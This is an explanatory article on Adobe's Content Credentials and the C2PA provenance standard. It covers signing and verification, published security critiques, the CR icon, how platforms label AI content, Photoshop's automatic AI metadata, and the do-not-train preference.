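# Adobe's Content Credentials: the labels, the CR icon, the do-not-train preference and the cameras

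## How Content Credentials work and where the CR icon appears

Content Credentials are signed records that software or a camera attaches to a photo, video, sound file or document. A record can show which tool made the file, when it was made, what edits followed and whether generative AI was used. The signature lets other software detect later tampering. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, helped create the open standard behind these records. Viewers who recognize Content Credentials know them by a small pin with the letters "CR".

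Work on Content Credentials began in 2019, when Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a membership group. The BBC and Microsoft had a similar effort called Project Origin. Both contributed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The CAI and C2PA have different jobs, though people use the names interchangeably. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, C2PA writes the specification, the CAI promotes it and publishes free developer tools, and "Content Credentials" is the public product name. C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Some of these companies also run platforms where they decide whether viewers see a credential.

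### From assertion to signature

The smallest unit of a record is the assertion, a single statement about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and allows companies to define their own. Two of the standard kinds are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published". The other ties the record to that one file by holding a hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes that changes if any byte does.

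Another field, the digital source type, records whether AI was involved, using values from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives separate values for media that a trained model made from scratch, existing media that a generative model corrected or enhanced, and human edits. Platforms that automatically label AI posts look for this field.

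The software then gathers references to all the assertions into a structure called a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest. A file can have several manifests, which are usually embedded in it but can also be stored in a separate file or a database.

Anyone can generate a private key, so a signature alone doesn't identify the signer. A signing certificate links the signature to a name. It uses the same X.509 format as the certificates behind secure websites, and a certificate authority issues it and can revoke it. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities that meet its rules. In June 2025 it opened a conformance programme to vet the products that sign with their certificates. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed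 by 14 May 2026, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

A record stops validating when its certificate expires, unless a trusted time-stamping service has confirmed that the record existed while the certificate was valid.

### One photo, three checks

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the camera computes the hash, writes a "created" action and signs the manifest. The photographer can then load the file into a checker, such as the CAI's free Verify site. Under C2PA's guidance, "valid" means that the record and the file are intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on the trust list. If the camera maker's certificate qualifies, the checker reports "trusted" and shows who signed, when and with what device.

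Next the photographer crops the picture in an editor that supports Content Credentials. The cropped file has different bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The editor therefore writes a second manifest, which starts with an "opened" action that points back to the original as its parent, adds the crop, and contains a new hash and a new signature. When it adds the parent, the editor also checks the camera's manifest and records the result. This record matters because the pixels outside the crop are gone, so nobody can repeat the camera's hash test from the cropped file. The checker reports "trusted" again, now with the editor's maker as the latest signer and the camera original one step back in the history.

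If the photographer had used a program that ignores credentials but leaves the old manifest in place, the hash test would have failed and the checker would have reported an invalid record. That result would not have shown whether the change was a harmless crop or a forgery.

Finally, the photographer uploads the picture to a site that recompresses images and drops their metadata. Anyone who downloads that copy and checks it gets "No Content Credentials found", the same result as for a file that never had credentials. C2PA says in its security notes that the design offers no protection against complete removal. A checker can sometimes use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find a stored copy of the record.

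### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that the protected data has not changed since. Under C2PA's current rules, products, not people, sign manifests, so the signer of the cropped photo is a software company. A newspaper that wants its own name on a picture has to add a separate identity assertion with a second certificate, under a specification from another body, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

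C2PA says that its records judge only whether the provenance data is well formed, untampered and from a known signer, not whether it is true. A photo of a staged scene can therefore carry a valid signature. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the evidence that viewers can draw on, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture took place, and that a signed history can leave out the step under dispute. Checkers read only what the maker or publisher put in and run no AI detection of their own, so they don't flag a generated image that has no record.

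### The April 2026 critique

In April 2026, security researchers Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues disputed even this limited guarantee in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They found only two security claims in the C2PA specifications: that a conforming checker can detect tampering with the credential, and that it can detect changes to the file, except inside an "exclusion range", a stretch of bytes that the hash leaves out.

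The researchers argue that any such system needs three more guarantees. The signing device and the checker should agree on the timestamp. Conforming checkers that use the same specification and trust lists should reach the same result on the same record. A change to any bit of the file should be detectable, with no part of the file excluded from the check. They conclude that C2PA provides none of the five guarantees.

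Much of that conclusion rests on revocation. When a signing key leaks, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but the specifications don't require a checker to look for revocations. C2PA made this check optional out of concern for privacy. A checker that does look may only query the issuer online, because C2PA forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, though the researchers consider such lists better for privacy. In one of their examples, Adobe's Inspect tool accepted an AI image that carried a Nikon camera's signature, months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. A second conforming checker called the same file invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

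Dates and places proved easier to falsify. A trusted timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. The researchers could therefore replace it, and the CAI's Verify site displayed the altered date. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts the GPS location in the exclusion range, which C2PA allows so that people can remove sensitive data later. The researchers wrote in a false location, and a conforming checker displayed it without a warning. They also found an image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires election officials to keep records for 22 months.

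A revoked certificate does harm only after someone has stolen a key or tricked a device into signing. The researchers' verdict that C2PA fails every goal depends heavily on that scenario, and they themselves call the underlying cryptography "battle tested". But the attacks on date and location need no stolen key, and when and where a picture was taken is often what an editor or a court most wants to know. The researchers advise keeping C2PA out of journalism, financial disclosure and legal evidence for now. That seems too strict for a newsroom that treats a credential as one clue among several, but about right for anyone who would treat it as proof.

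C2PA does not appear to have answered the paper publicly. Its fullest defence dates from September 2025, before the paper. In it, C2PA describes X.509 certificates as well-established practice going back more than 30 years and cites two outside reviews. One is a January 2025 information sheet by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and its partners. Edward Zieglar, who co-wrote the paper, also works at the NSA. IPTC wrote in July 2026 that recent versions had dealt with the early flaws, for example by requiring secure timestamps. The researchers, however, say that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that the current version, 2.4, addressed none of their concerns.

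C2PA advises buyers to treat a pass in its conformance programme as an independent sign that a product implements the standard correctly. But Golaszewski and colleagues, who examined version 0.1 of the programme, say it certifies products without technical review.

### The CR icon

C2PA introduced the icon on 10 October 2023. C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023) describes two years of research and design, guided by criteria the group had set early on. The icon had to convey trust, show that more information was available, be immediately clear to anyone, and be simple enough to work in many settings and on different backgrounds. The result was a minimalist pin containing the letters "CR". "CC" would have been the obvious abbreviation, but people already associated it with Creative Commons, the free-licence organisation.

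Adobe and the BBC designed the CR icon as co-chairs of C2PA's user-experience task force, and it was unveiled at Adobe's annual MAX conference. But C2PA is the body that issues the icon. It made the icon part of its standard and calls it open source, so that any company can build it into a product.

Andy Parsons, who runs the CAI at Adobe, compared the panel behind the icon to a nutrition label. The comparison is fair, because a nutrition label lists what is in the food and lets people judge it for themselves. Parsons also hoped the icon would become as common as the copyright symbol. That would require people to know what it meant, but at launch PetaPixel described it as an AI warning in the headline *Adobe Creates New Symbol That Flags Content as AI-Generated*. The icon can also appear on an untouched photograph.

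Mark Wilson worried about the opposite error in Fast Company Middle East's *A super group of companies reveals an icon to combat misinformation*, where he described a mock advertisement for a chicken sandwich with doughnuts for buns. A viewer could take the pin in the corner to mean that the restaurant sells the sandwich, but the pin only establishes where the image came from. Wilson also objected to the red X that the launch design added to the pin when someone edited a credentialed image without signing the change. A fully generated image of a hamburger could carry a clean pin, while a photo of a real one could get the red X because a single pixel had been altered. A forger who removed the metadata would get no mark.

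Parsons told Wilson that the aim was transparency, and that the pin should mean "this is an authentic photo from a Leica camera", without guaranteeing that what the photo shows is true. According to Wilson, Parsons himself conflated the two ideas several times in the interview. The confusion stems from the design criteria, because a mark designed to convey trust tends to make people trust the picture as well as its provenance record.

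### Where viewers see it

Most viewers never see the icon. IPTC notes that credentials do not show by default and that readers generally need a browser extension, such as Adobe's for Chrome, to see the pin. Adobe names two platforms where the pin appears without an extension, LinkedIn and Adobe's own portfolio site, Behance. On LinkedIn the pin sits in the top left corner of the image, and clicking it shows the tool and the owner of the certificate. LinkedIn strips the credential from the image it displays, so readers cannot check that image elsewhere. YouTube uses the data to show its own notices, such as one saying that a camera captured the footage, and TikTok reads the data on upload to apply an AI label.

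Governments have begun to use the records too. The US Defense Department displays them on DVIDS, its public image and video service. On 6 October 2026 the UK government announced a trial lasting several weeks on some of its digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* sends readers to Adobe's Inspect tool and tells them they can verify that content "has not been changed in a misleading way". A checker can show that a file has changed, but it can't establish whether the change is misleading, so readers have to decide that themselves.

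In October 2025, The Washington Post ran the most direct test of whether Content Credentials survive on ordinary social media. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), its reporters generated a clip with OpenAI's video app Sora, confirmed that it carried a credential naming OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight major platforms with default settings. None kept the credential or gave users access to it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The test used one clip from one generator, so it can't show how often platforms drop or hide credentials, but the consistent result leaves little doubt about normal practice at the time.

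Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, measured whether platforms visibly label AI content, regardless of what they then do with the record. In its first audit, also in October 2025, five platforms correctly labeled 169 of 516 posts. Its second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traced many of the gaps to the kind of metadata each platform reads. Google and OpenAI put the AI declaration in a C2PA manifest, while Meta, a member of C2PA's steering committee, put it in ordinary photo metadata.

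| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Caught everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read both kinds of metadata but missed Google's more complex manifests |
| YouTube | about 50% | Caught everything from OpenAI, missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | about a third | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Caught some of Meta's images; seems not to read C2PA data |

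Parsons conceded to Indicator in 2025 that display was inconsistent, and said that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it. The results of the two kinds of audit are therefore compatible, because a platform can read the credential at upload, decide whether to add a label, and then discard it.

Publishers sometimes have good reason to remove credentials. IPTC advises newsrooms to strip existing credentials before publication and sign the file again, so that a location or capture time does not endanger a source. But routine stripping undermines C2PA's advice to treat files without valid credentials cautiously. As long as platforms discard credentials from authentic and deceptive files alike, readers can infer almost nothing about a picture on social media from a missing credential.

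There is less controlled evidence on how viewers interpret the labels than there is evidence on platforms. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, a Media Futures study that IPTC points to, examined how 6,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway understood C2PA markings. The increase in trust reported in its title will encourage publishers deciding whether to sign their content. But it doesn't resolve Wilson's worry, because trust can also rise among people who mistake the pin for a guarantee of truth. An explicit label may leave less room for that mistake. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake, The Washington Post reports. The CR pin can appear on both camera photos and generated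 images, so viewers have to open the panel to learn which they are looking at.

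## Photoshop, Lightroom and Firefly: from an optional record to an automatic AI label

Adobe at first made Content Credentials optional in Photoshop and in Lightroom, its program for organising and developing photos. Users could turn them on and attach one when exporting a picture. The main exception was Firefly, Adobe's family of generative AI models, whose website added credentials automatically. In August 2026 Adobe extended this to the rest of its software, which now attaches a C2PA record whenever someone uses a qualifying generative tool. Users cannot switch it off.

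### The optional record

Adobe's *Use Content Credentials*, a help page from September 2025, describes what a record could contain. Every credential included the name of the app or device that wrote it, and it could also include previews of other files used in the work. The user could add a name, social media accounts and a general list of the kinds of edits made, such as cropping or changes to colour or exposure. A viewer could learn from the list that someone had changed the exposure, but not by how much.

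Users could also choose to keep the record inside the file, in Adobe's public cloud, or both. The cloud copy survived if a website removed the metadata.

This suited photographers who wanted to document honest editing, but anyone who wanted to hide their use of AI could leave the setting off.

### How far "every Firefly output" held

In an older overview, Adobe promised credentials on "all content generated with Adobe Firefly". By September 2025, Adobe described automatic credentials more narrowly, as applying to content from the Firefly website and from Firefly's programming interface, which lets other software use the models. Both pages give text-to-image generation as the example, and neither covers video and audio separately. In its August 2026 documentation, Adobe named images, video, audio and text, but still referred customers to each app's pages for what that app supports.

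Firefly also powers tools inside Photoshop, which did not add credentials consistently. In the Adobe forum thread *Forced Content Credentials on my Art* (2023), an artist complained that Photoshop 25 was adding a credential although the setting was off. The forum user SK321 (2024) described the same behaviour in December 2024, in *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill*. Two months later, SK321 generated an entire image in Photoshop 26.3, and the export window showed that credentials were not enabled. In March 2026, a volunteer expert replied to LiquidFractal (2026) in *Will Content Credentials ever be optional?* after exporting an image made with Generative Fill, which creates picture content from a text prompt, and finding no credential in the file.

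These are individual reports from different versions and settings, but they show that using Firefly inside Photoshop did not reliably produce a credential before August 2026.

### The August 2026 change

Adobe rolled out the automatic AI metadata during August across Creative Cloud (including Photoshop and Lightroom), its document apps, Firefly and its marketing software. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, the metadata also covers other companies' models when customers use them inside supported Adobe tools. Older work does not gain a record, but files from the Firefly website and other apps that already added one keep it.

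Adobe lists five things that the record may include:

- the application used
- the generative model used
- whether AI generated the content wholly or modified it
- the date and time of the AI use
- a unique identifier

The automatic label does not include the user's name or the list of ordinary edits. Those belong to the optional Content Credentials, which users still control in Photoshop's settings. Turning Content Credentials off does not remove the AI label, and this often confuses users. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, describes a Lightroom user who had turned Content Credentials off but still found an AI label on photos edited with Generative Remove. A forum moderator replied that this was by design.

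When someone combines several images, the new file gets its own record and keeps the history of each source. A layout that includes a stock picture can therefore carry an AI record from whoever made the picture.

Adobe adds nothing visible to the image. Its *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ* links to instructions for adding a watermark by hand and leaves customers to work out whether the law where they publish requires one.

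### What the two laws require

Adobe attributes the change, and the lack of an off switch, to new transparency laws, naming the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. Both make the company that provides the generative tool responsible for labelling, so Adobe cannot leave compliance to each user's preferences.

The California duties began on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed them from January. They apply to providers of generative systems that are open to people in California and have more than a million monthly users or visitors. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer users an optional visible label and a free tool for checking content.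 Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. Under a 2025 amendment, large online platforms are due to have their own duties from January 2027, including telling users when a file contains provenance data.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that they were artificially generated or manipulated. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Photoshop 2027* that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December. A separate paragraph of the article requires anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes, whether a person or an organisation, to disclose that they have done so.

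Adobe's five fields fit the two laws closely. The date, identifier and system name come from California's list, and the terms "wholly generated" and "modified" resemble the European wording.

But the European duty does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input. Removing a spot from a portrait looks like standard editing, so European law may not require a label for it. California's act has no comparable exception for small edits. Adobe says only that "qualifying" tools trigger the metadata and does not explain whether it relies on the European exception. Januschewsky looked for a complete list of qualifying tools on Adobe's site and did not find one.

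### Removing one blemish

Suppose a photographer leaves the optional Content Credentials off and removes a blemish from a portrait using Photoshop's Remove tool set to "Generative AI on". A generative model creates new skin to cover the spot, and the exported JPEG still contains a C2PA record. That record can name Photoshop and the model, give the time, and describe the picture as modified with generative AI.

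Photoshop's Spot Healing Brush covers the same spot using the surrounding skin, without a generative model. Under Adobe's rule, the exported file gets no automatic AI metadata, even though the two portraits may look identical.

The Remove tool makes it hard to tell which of these has happened. Since October 2024 it has had three settings, according to *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026): generative AI on, generative AI off, and Auto, in which Photoshop chooses the technology area by area. A photographer who leaves the tool on Auto may not notice the choice.

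Photographers have tried to draw up their own lists. In September 2025 the Canadian Association for Photographic Art sorted the tools into "safe" and "flagged" in its *AI Tool Guidelines*. Most of the list still agrees with Adobe's rule, but it mistakenly puts the automatic setting of Find Distractions, a feature for removing clutter, under both headings. It also leaves out several tools in Photoshop 28.0 because it predates them. Adobe released that version on 10 November 2026 and sells it as Photoshop 2027.

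| Tool | CAPA's list, September 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot Healing Brush, Clone Stamp | No credential | Not generative, so outside Adobe's rule |
| Remove tool, generative AI off | No credential | Outside Adobe's rule |
| Remove tool, generative AI on | Credential | AI metadata under Adobe's rule |
| Remove tool, Auto | Credential | Depends on what Photoshop chooses |
| Generative Fill | Credential | AI metadata in Brinsa's export test |
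| Lightroom's Generative Remove | Credential if the user selects "Use Generative AI" | AI metadata even with Content Credentials off |
| Relight, which adds virtual lights | Not on the list | Unconfirmed |

Photographers also need to be careful with the Crop tool. If they drag the frame beyond the edge of the picture, Photoshop may fill the new area with generated content, depending on the tool's settings. Fstoppers' *Photoshop's New Blemish Tool Keeps Skin Texture Intact* describes another new feature, an automatic blemish control in Camera Raw 18.5, Photoshop's module for developing unprocessed camera files. CAPA's list doesn't include this control.

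Brinsa tested Photoshop 2027 by using Generative Fill and exporting the result with both credential settings at "None". Every JPEG, PNG and WebP file carried the AI record. Only a BMP, an old format that can't store the record, came out without one. Photoshop warned him only at export, when the edit was already in the file.

Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI That The New York Times Told Photographers* (2026), an article written by an AI model, reports that the site DIY Photography found that basic blemish retouching in Photoshop 2027 produces the AI tag. The article doesn't identify the tool or its setting. The Remove tool on Auto could produce the tag under Adobe's rule, so the claim is weak evidence that Adobe also labels non-generative retouching.

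### Meta's "Made with AI"

The trouble with labelling small edits became public in 2024, when Meta began putting "Made with AI" on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta relied on signals in the files, including those that Photoshop wrote. In June, SK321 complained that the label had appeared on photographs in which Generative Fill had only extended a background or removed an unwanted object. SK321 said clients would now think AI had made pictures that had taken hours to stage and shoot.

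Another person in the thread, who makes handmade goods, took down a Facebook post because the label would make customers suspicious of the product photos. An advertiser on Instagram, also in the thread, described a stream of abuse from people who assumed that the whole product was generated from a prompt.

They disagreed about whom to blame. A forum moderator rewrote the thread's title to make clear that Meta applied the label, not Photoshop. SK321 had never said otherwise, and the advertiser held Adobe partly responsible for disclosing the tools at all. Some regulars had little sympathy and said that if the edits were so small, the older tools would work just as well.

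Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September, according to Brinsa, it moved the label into a menu for content it detected as AI-edited and kept it in plain view for content it detected as AI-generated. This was close to what the photographers had asked for. One had written that a picture with a small spot removed was edited with AI, not made with it.

### Labels that outlast the edit

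Another complaint was about Photoshop itself. SK321 reported in December 2024 that a single stroke with a generative tool triggered the credential, even if the user immediately undid the stroke or deleted the layer. In a test described in LiquidFractal's thread in April 2026, the volunteer expert ThioJoe deleted every layer of a document, added a blank white one, and still got the AI notice. Another volunteer explained that Photoshop records that the tool was used and does not check what remains in the picture.

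The artists have the stronger argument. An AI label may accurately record that someone used generative AI at some point during editing, but a viewer will take it as a description of the image, so the label is misleading on a blank white canvas.

One complaint was harder to assess. LiquidFractal objected that Photoshop attributed a piece of digital art to Firefly, which the artist refuses to use. The work included a ready-made mock-up, and another user asked whether its component files were free of AI. A record inherited from those files would explain the label, but nobody in the thread settled the question.

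In June 2026, ahweber (2026) reported in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports, regardless of AI usage* that Photoshop was adding credentials to every export, even when no AI had been used. One volunteer replied that users could not refuse the AI label, but a second said they had just used Generative Remove in Photoshop 27.8 and had been able to decline it. Ahweber's most practical complaint was that the export window didn't show which action had caused the credential or how to fix it. A request for a single switch to disable all generative AI in Photoshop had 158 votes at the time.

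Meanwhile, forum users shared ways to strip the metadata, and one removed it from every file right after saving. So the automatic label stays mainly on the work of people who don't mind it or don't know about it, and anyone who wants to deceive viewers can remove it in seconds.

### The New York Times instruction

In November 2026 the problem reached news photography. Meaghan Looram, director of photography at The New York Times, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department, told freelance photographers to stop using Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. For now, the instruction covers version 28.0.0 and every later update. A photographer posted the email on Threads, and a Times spokesman confirmed it to the press on 24 November.

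The editors' two reasons were that some functions use generative AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and that using them "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". They did not name the functions, and Brinsa found no Times photograph that had been altered or wrongly labelled. According to MacTechNews' *Aufdringliche KI*, a photographer replying on Threads said that other editors and agencies had sent similar emails.

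The blemish example hardly applies at the Times, whose ethics rules forbid photographers to add or remove people or objects. The paper said in 2025 that it does not retouch photos and makes only minimal colour adjustments. A photographer who tidied up a news picture with the Spot Healing Brush would risk breaking those rules without leaving any AI metadata. The instruction makes most sense as a guard against tools that photographers believe are allowed but that generate content, such as a crop that fills in a missing corner.

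The Verge reported that even older options such as automated selection "may now be considered part of the AI suite", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026). Being considered part of the suite is different from leaving an AI label. Adobe says that the metadata applies only to generative tools and not to "traditional AI-powered features", which would normally include automatic subject selection. No published test contradicts Adobe, but the rule is of limited use to photographers who can't tell which tools are generative.

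Adobe had not answered any press enquiries about the instruction by 26 November, according to Januschewsky. Its labelling FAQ is the closest thing to a response.

Going back to Photoshop 2026 satisfies the Times but doesn't guarantee a file without AI metadata, because the automatic metadata arrived in August, before version 28.0. The older version just has fewer tools that can trigger it. Brinsa still thinks the Times chose well, since a photographer on deadline can check a version number in seconds but can't check what a tool does internally. The choice is reasonable as a stopgap, but it will become harder to sustain as Photoshop 2026 ages. Checking each finished file for AI metadata before filing would address the editors' concern more directly.

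Some photojournalists want a version of Photoshop without AI. Brian Palmer (2025), who teaches journalism at the University of Richmond, asked Adobe for a "Photoshop Neutral". Shibu reports in *Adobe Says Creators 'Need to Embrace' AI* that Adobe doesn't plan to offer AI-free versions of its apps.

### A removed speck and an invented scene

In Adobe's metadata, a street scene generated from a prompt counts as wholly generated, while a photograph with a speck removed counts as modified. C2PA's own vocabulary makes a similar distinction. The objection behind all these disputes, that one label covers both, is therefore wrong about the metadata if taken literally. The Times email obscures the distinction because it refers only to photographs identified as "AI-generated".

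Some platforms seem to use the distinction. When Brinsa posted a Photoshop export containing the AI record to LinkedIn, the CR icon appeared in the post editor but not in the published post, while an image generated in Firefly kept its icon. A forum volunteer had noticed the same pattern on LinkedIn in early 2025.

The objection is much stronger within the "modified" category. An image gets the same value whether a photographer used a generative tool to remove a speck or a forger used one to add a weapon to a protester's hand. None of Adobe's five fields records where the image was changed or how much. Measuring the altered area wouldn't solve this, because a weapon can take up fewer pixels than a stretch of extended sky.

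A missing label also doesn't mean that the picture has changed little. CAPA lists Sky Replacement among the tools that add no credential, provided the photographer also took the picture of the new sky. Replacing the sky in a news photograph can change its meaning far more than removing a speck, yet under Adobe's rule only the speck's removal may leave an AI label. The metadata identifies the technology used, but an editor needs the original file for comparison to judge the edit itself.

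## The Content Authenticity web app and the do-not-train preference

Adobe's Content Authenticity app is a free website where creators sign finished pictures with their name and accounts, and can ask that generative AI models not train on those pictures. The app doesn't record how they made the pictures. Adobe's automatic AI metadata, by contrast, names the tool but not the person who used it.

Adobe (2024) announced the app on 8 October 2024. It cited its own survey, in which 56% of creators worried that AI developers would train models on their work without consent and 91% wanted a reliable way to attach their name to their work. A private beta followed, and the public beta opened on 24 April 2025. PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App* (2025) recommended the app to photographers who struggle to get credit for their pictures or to prove that the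 pictures are not AI-generated.

### Signing a picture

An illustrator who wants to sign 30 drawings before posting them can log in on a desktop computer with an Adobe account, with or without a paid subscription, and select the files. The files can come from any company's software. Adobe accepts up to 50 JPG or PNG files at a time, each no larger than 20 MB. According to Adobe's troubleshooting page, they must also be at least 256 by 256 pixels and use RGB, the colour format for screens, so an illustrator who prepares work for print in CMYK has to convert it first.

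Next the illustrator decides how to identify themselves. Adobe's *Manage Preferences*, a help page from March 2026, lists the options: a name verified through LinkedIn, an Adobe account name that viewers can see is unverified, and links to social media accounts. LinkedIn checks a government ID or similar document, but the name in the credential can differ from the legal name as long as the legal name is visible on the LinkedIn profile. To link a social media account, the illustrator only has to log in to it. Pia Blumenthal, who leads the app's design, says in Adobe Design's *Behind the design* that this suits people who work under another name or want to keep theirs private.

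The illustrator then ticks the do-not-train box if they want it, confirms that the work is theirs and applies the credentials. The app returns a zip folder of new, signed copies. The files on the illustrator's computer and any copies already online remain unsigned. Nobody can edit the credential afterwards.

To document how a drawing was made, the illustrator would have had to turn on Content Credentials in Photoshop or Fresco, Adobe's drawing app, before starting work. The web app can add a name to that record.

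The app has grown less than Adobe promised. The 2024 announcement included audio and video, but in October 2026 Adobe's *Chrome browser extension overview* still described the app as a way for creators to sign their images. The March help page still called it a beta. Adobe has instead added video signing to its editing software. Premiere can attach the verified name, accounts and AI opt-out request that a user has set in the web app, and in April 2026 Adobe added credential preferences to Media Encoder, its video export program (Adobe, 2026).

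When the public beta opened, Creative Bloq's *The new Content Authenticity web app launches at Adobe MAX London* described a plan to carry the same preferences across Adobe's apps. Almost a year later, neither Photoshop nor Lightroom could add a verified name or the do-not-train preference, so a photographer who finishes a picture in Lightroom has to export it and add them on the website.

### Inspect and the Chrome extension

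Adobe's Inspect tool reads far more formats than the app can sign, including unprocessed DNG photos, video, audio and PDF documents. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the inspect tool on Adobe Content Authenticity (Beta)* describes three panels. One shows the picture and its signer, another arranges the source images in a tree, and the third lists the recorded edits, any AI use and the creator's linked accounts. A slider lets users compare a source image with the result. If the signer is not on C2PA's trust list, Inspect shows "Unrecognized".

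The free Chrome extension shows only the most recent credentials, according to Adobe's *Use the Chrome extension*, so users have to click through to Inspect for the earlier history. Adobe's Chrome Web Store listing shows about 5,000 users and an average rating of 2.7 from seven reviews. Seven ratings are weak evidence of quality, but 5,000 users is a tiny audience for a tool meant to make up for what the platforms hide.

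### How a screenshot leads back to its record

Because platforms so often strip metadata, the app creates durable credentials. It does three things to each drawing when the illustrator signs it:

1. It writes the signed record into the file and stores a copy in Adobe's public cloud.
2. It changes the pixels very slightly to embed an invisible watermark, which contains an identifier for the record.
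3. It computes a fingerprint, a short code based on what the picture looks like, and stores it with a small thumbnail. Unlike the hash in the signed record, the fingerprint stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

If someone posts a screenshot of the drawing, the new file has no metadata, but the watermark is in the pixels and usually survives. The Chrome extension reads the identifier from the watermark, fetches the record from Adobe's cloud and shows the illustrator's name. If the watermark is too damaged to read, Inspect can search the cloud for similar pictures, and the user can judge whether one of them is the original.

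The fingerprint also guards against a forger who copies the watermark onto a different picture. The watermark would lead to the illustrator's record, but the forger's picture would not match the fingerprint stored there. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes each layer of the design as covering a weakness in another.

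Checking for a watermark also requires knowing which company's system to use. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc demonstrate a shared, open-source watermark that identifies that system.

The cloud copy can compromise users' privacy. In December 2025, the forum user krapiak (2025) reported in *How can I remove my work from the Content Credentials cloud* that they had accidentally uploaded photos while exporting them, and objected that anyone could now see the original raw image. At the time, only Adobe's staff could remove such records. Since February 2026, users have been able to manage them on the app's website.

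### What Microsoft's researchers concluded

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined how much these layers add to one another. They worked out 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from the metadata, watermark and fingerprint after various attacks and errors, and found that 20 justify high confidence. They did not estimate how common each combination is, so the share of pictures that would pass can't be worked out from these figures.

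In all 20, either the file still contains a valid signed record whose hash matches, or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file exactly. A fingerprint match alone is never enough, because different pictures can produce the same fingerprint and attackers can manipulate fingerprints. The researchers would leave fingerprint matching to investigators who check each match by hand.

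By this standard, the screenshot recovery that Adobe advertises gives a low-confidence result, since a screenshot can't match the original's hash. The researchers advise against showing such results to the public, who might trust them too much. This advice seems too strict for deciding whom to credit, because a viewer can compare the screenshot with the stored thumbnail, but it is right for checking whether the picture has changed since the artist signed it.

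Young and colleagues say that skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks, and that robust methods are still lacking for images made only of pure black and white, which some illustrators produce. Adobe's extension is a public watermark reader, and they warn that attackers can use such readers to test their attempts. They recommend extra safeguards before a company releases one.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, March 2026) showed that the layers can also contradict each other. A picture can have a valid credential that presents it as human work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Each passes its own check because neither check takes account of the other. The researchers propose that checkers read both and report any conflict. Their own joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly,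 so the problem looks fixable, but they knew of no checker in use that compared the two.

The finding concerns watermarks that AI companies use to mark generated images. Adobe's watermark is instead used to recover the credential, whether that credential is true or false.

### What the preference says

The do-not-train preference is an assertion inside the credential. It began as part of the C2PA standard, but C2PA removed it in version 2.0. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which also defines identity assertions, then took it over. An AI company can therefore follow the current C2PA standard in full without looking for the preference.

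CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* covers four uses of a work:

- data mining, or analysing the work for patterns
- AI inference, or giving the work to a trained model as input
- training AI models that are not generative
- training generative AI models

For each use, the creator can choose "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained", and can add a line of text explaining the constraint, such as a requirement to buy a licence.

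Adobe's app has a single checkbox for this preference, which reads "I request that generative AI models not train on or use my content". Illustrators can't use it to refuse training while still letting people give a drawing to a model as a reference, and they can't use it to name a price. To tick the box, they must include a verified name or at least one social media account, a requirement Adobe says supports "transparency and responsible use".

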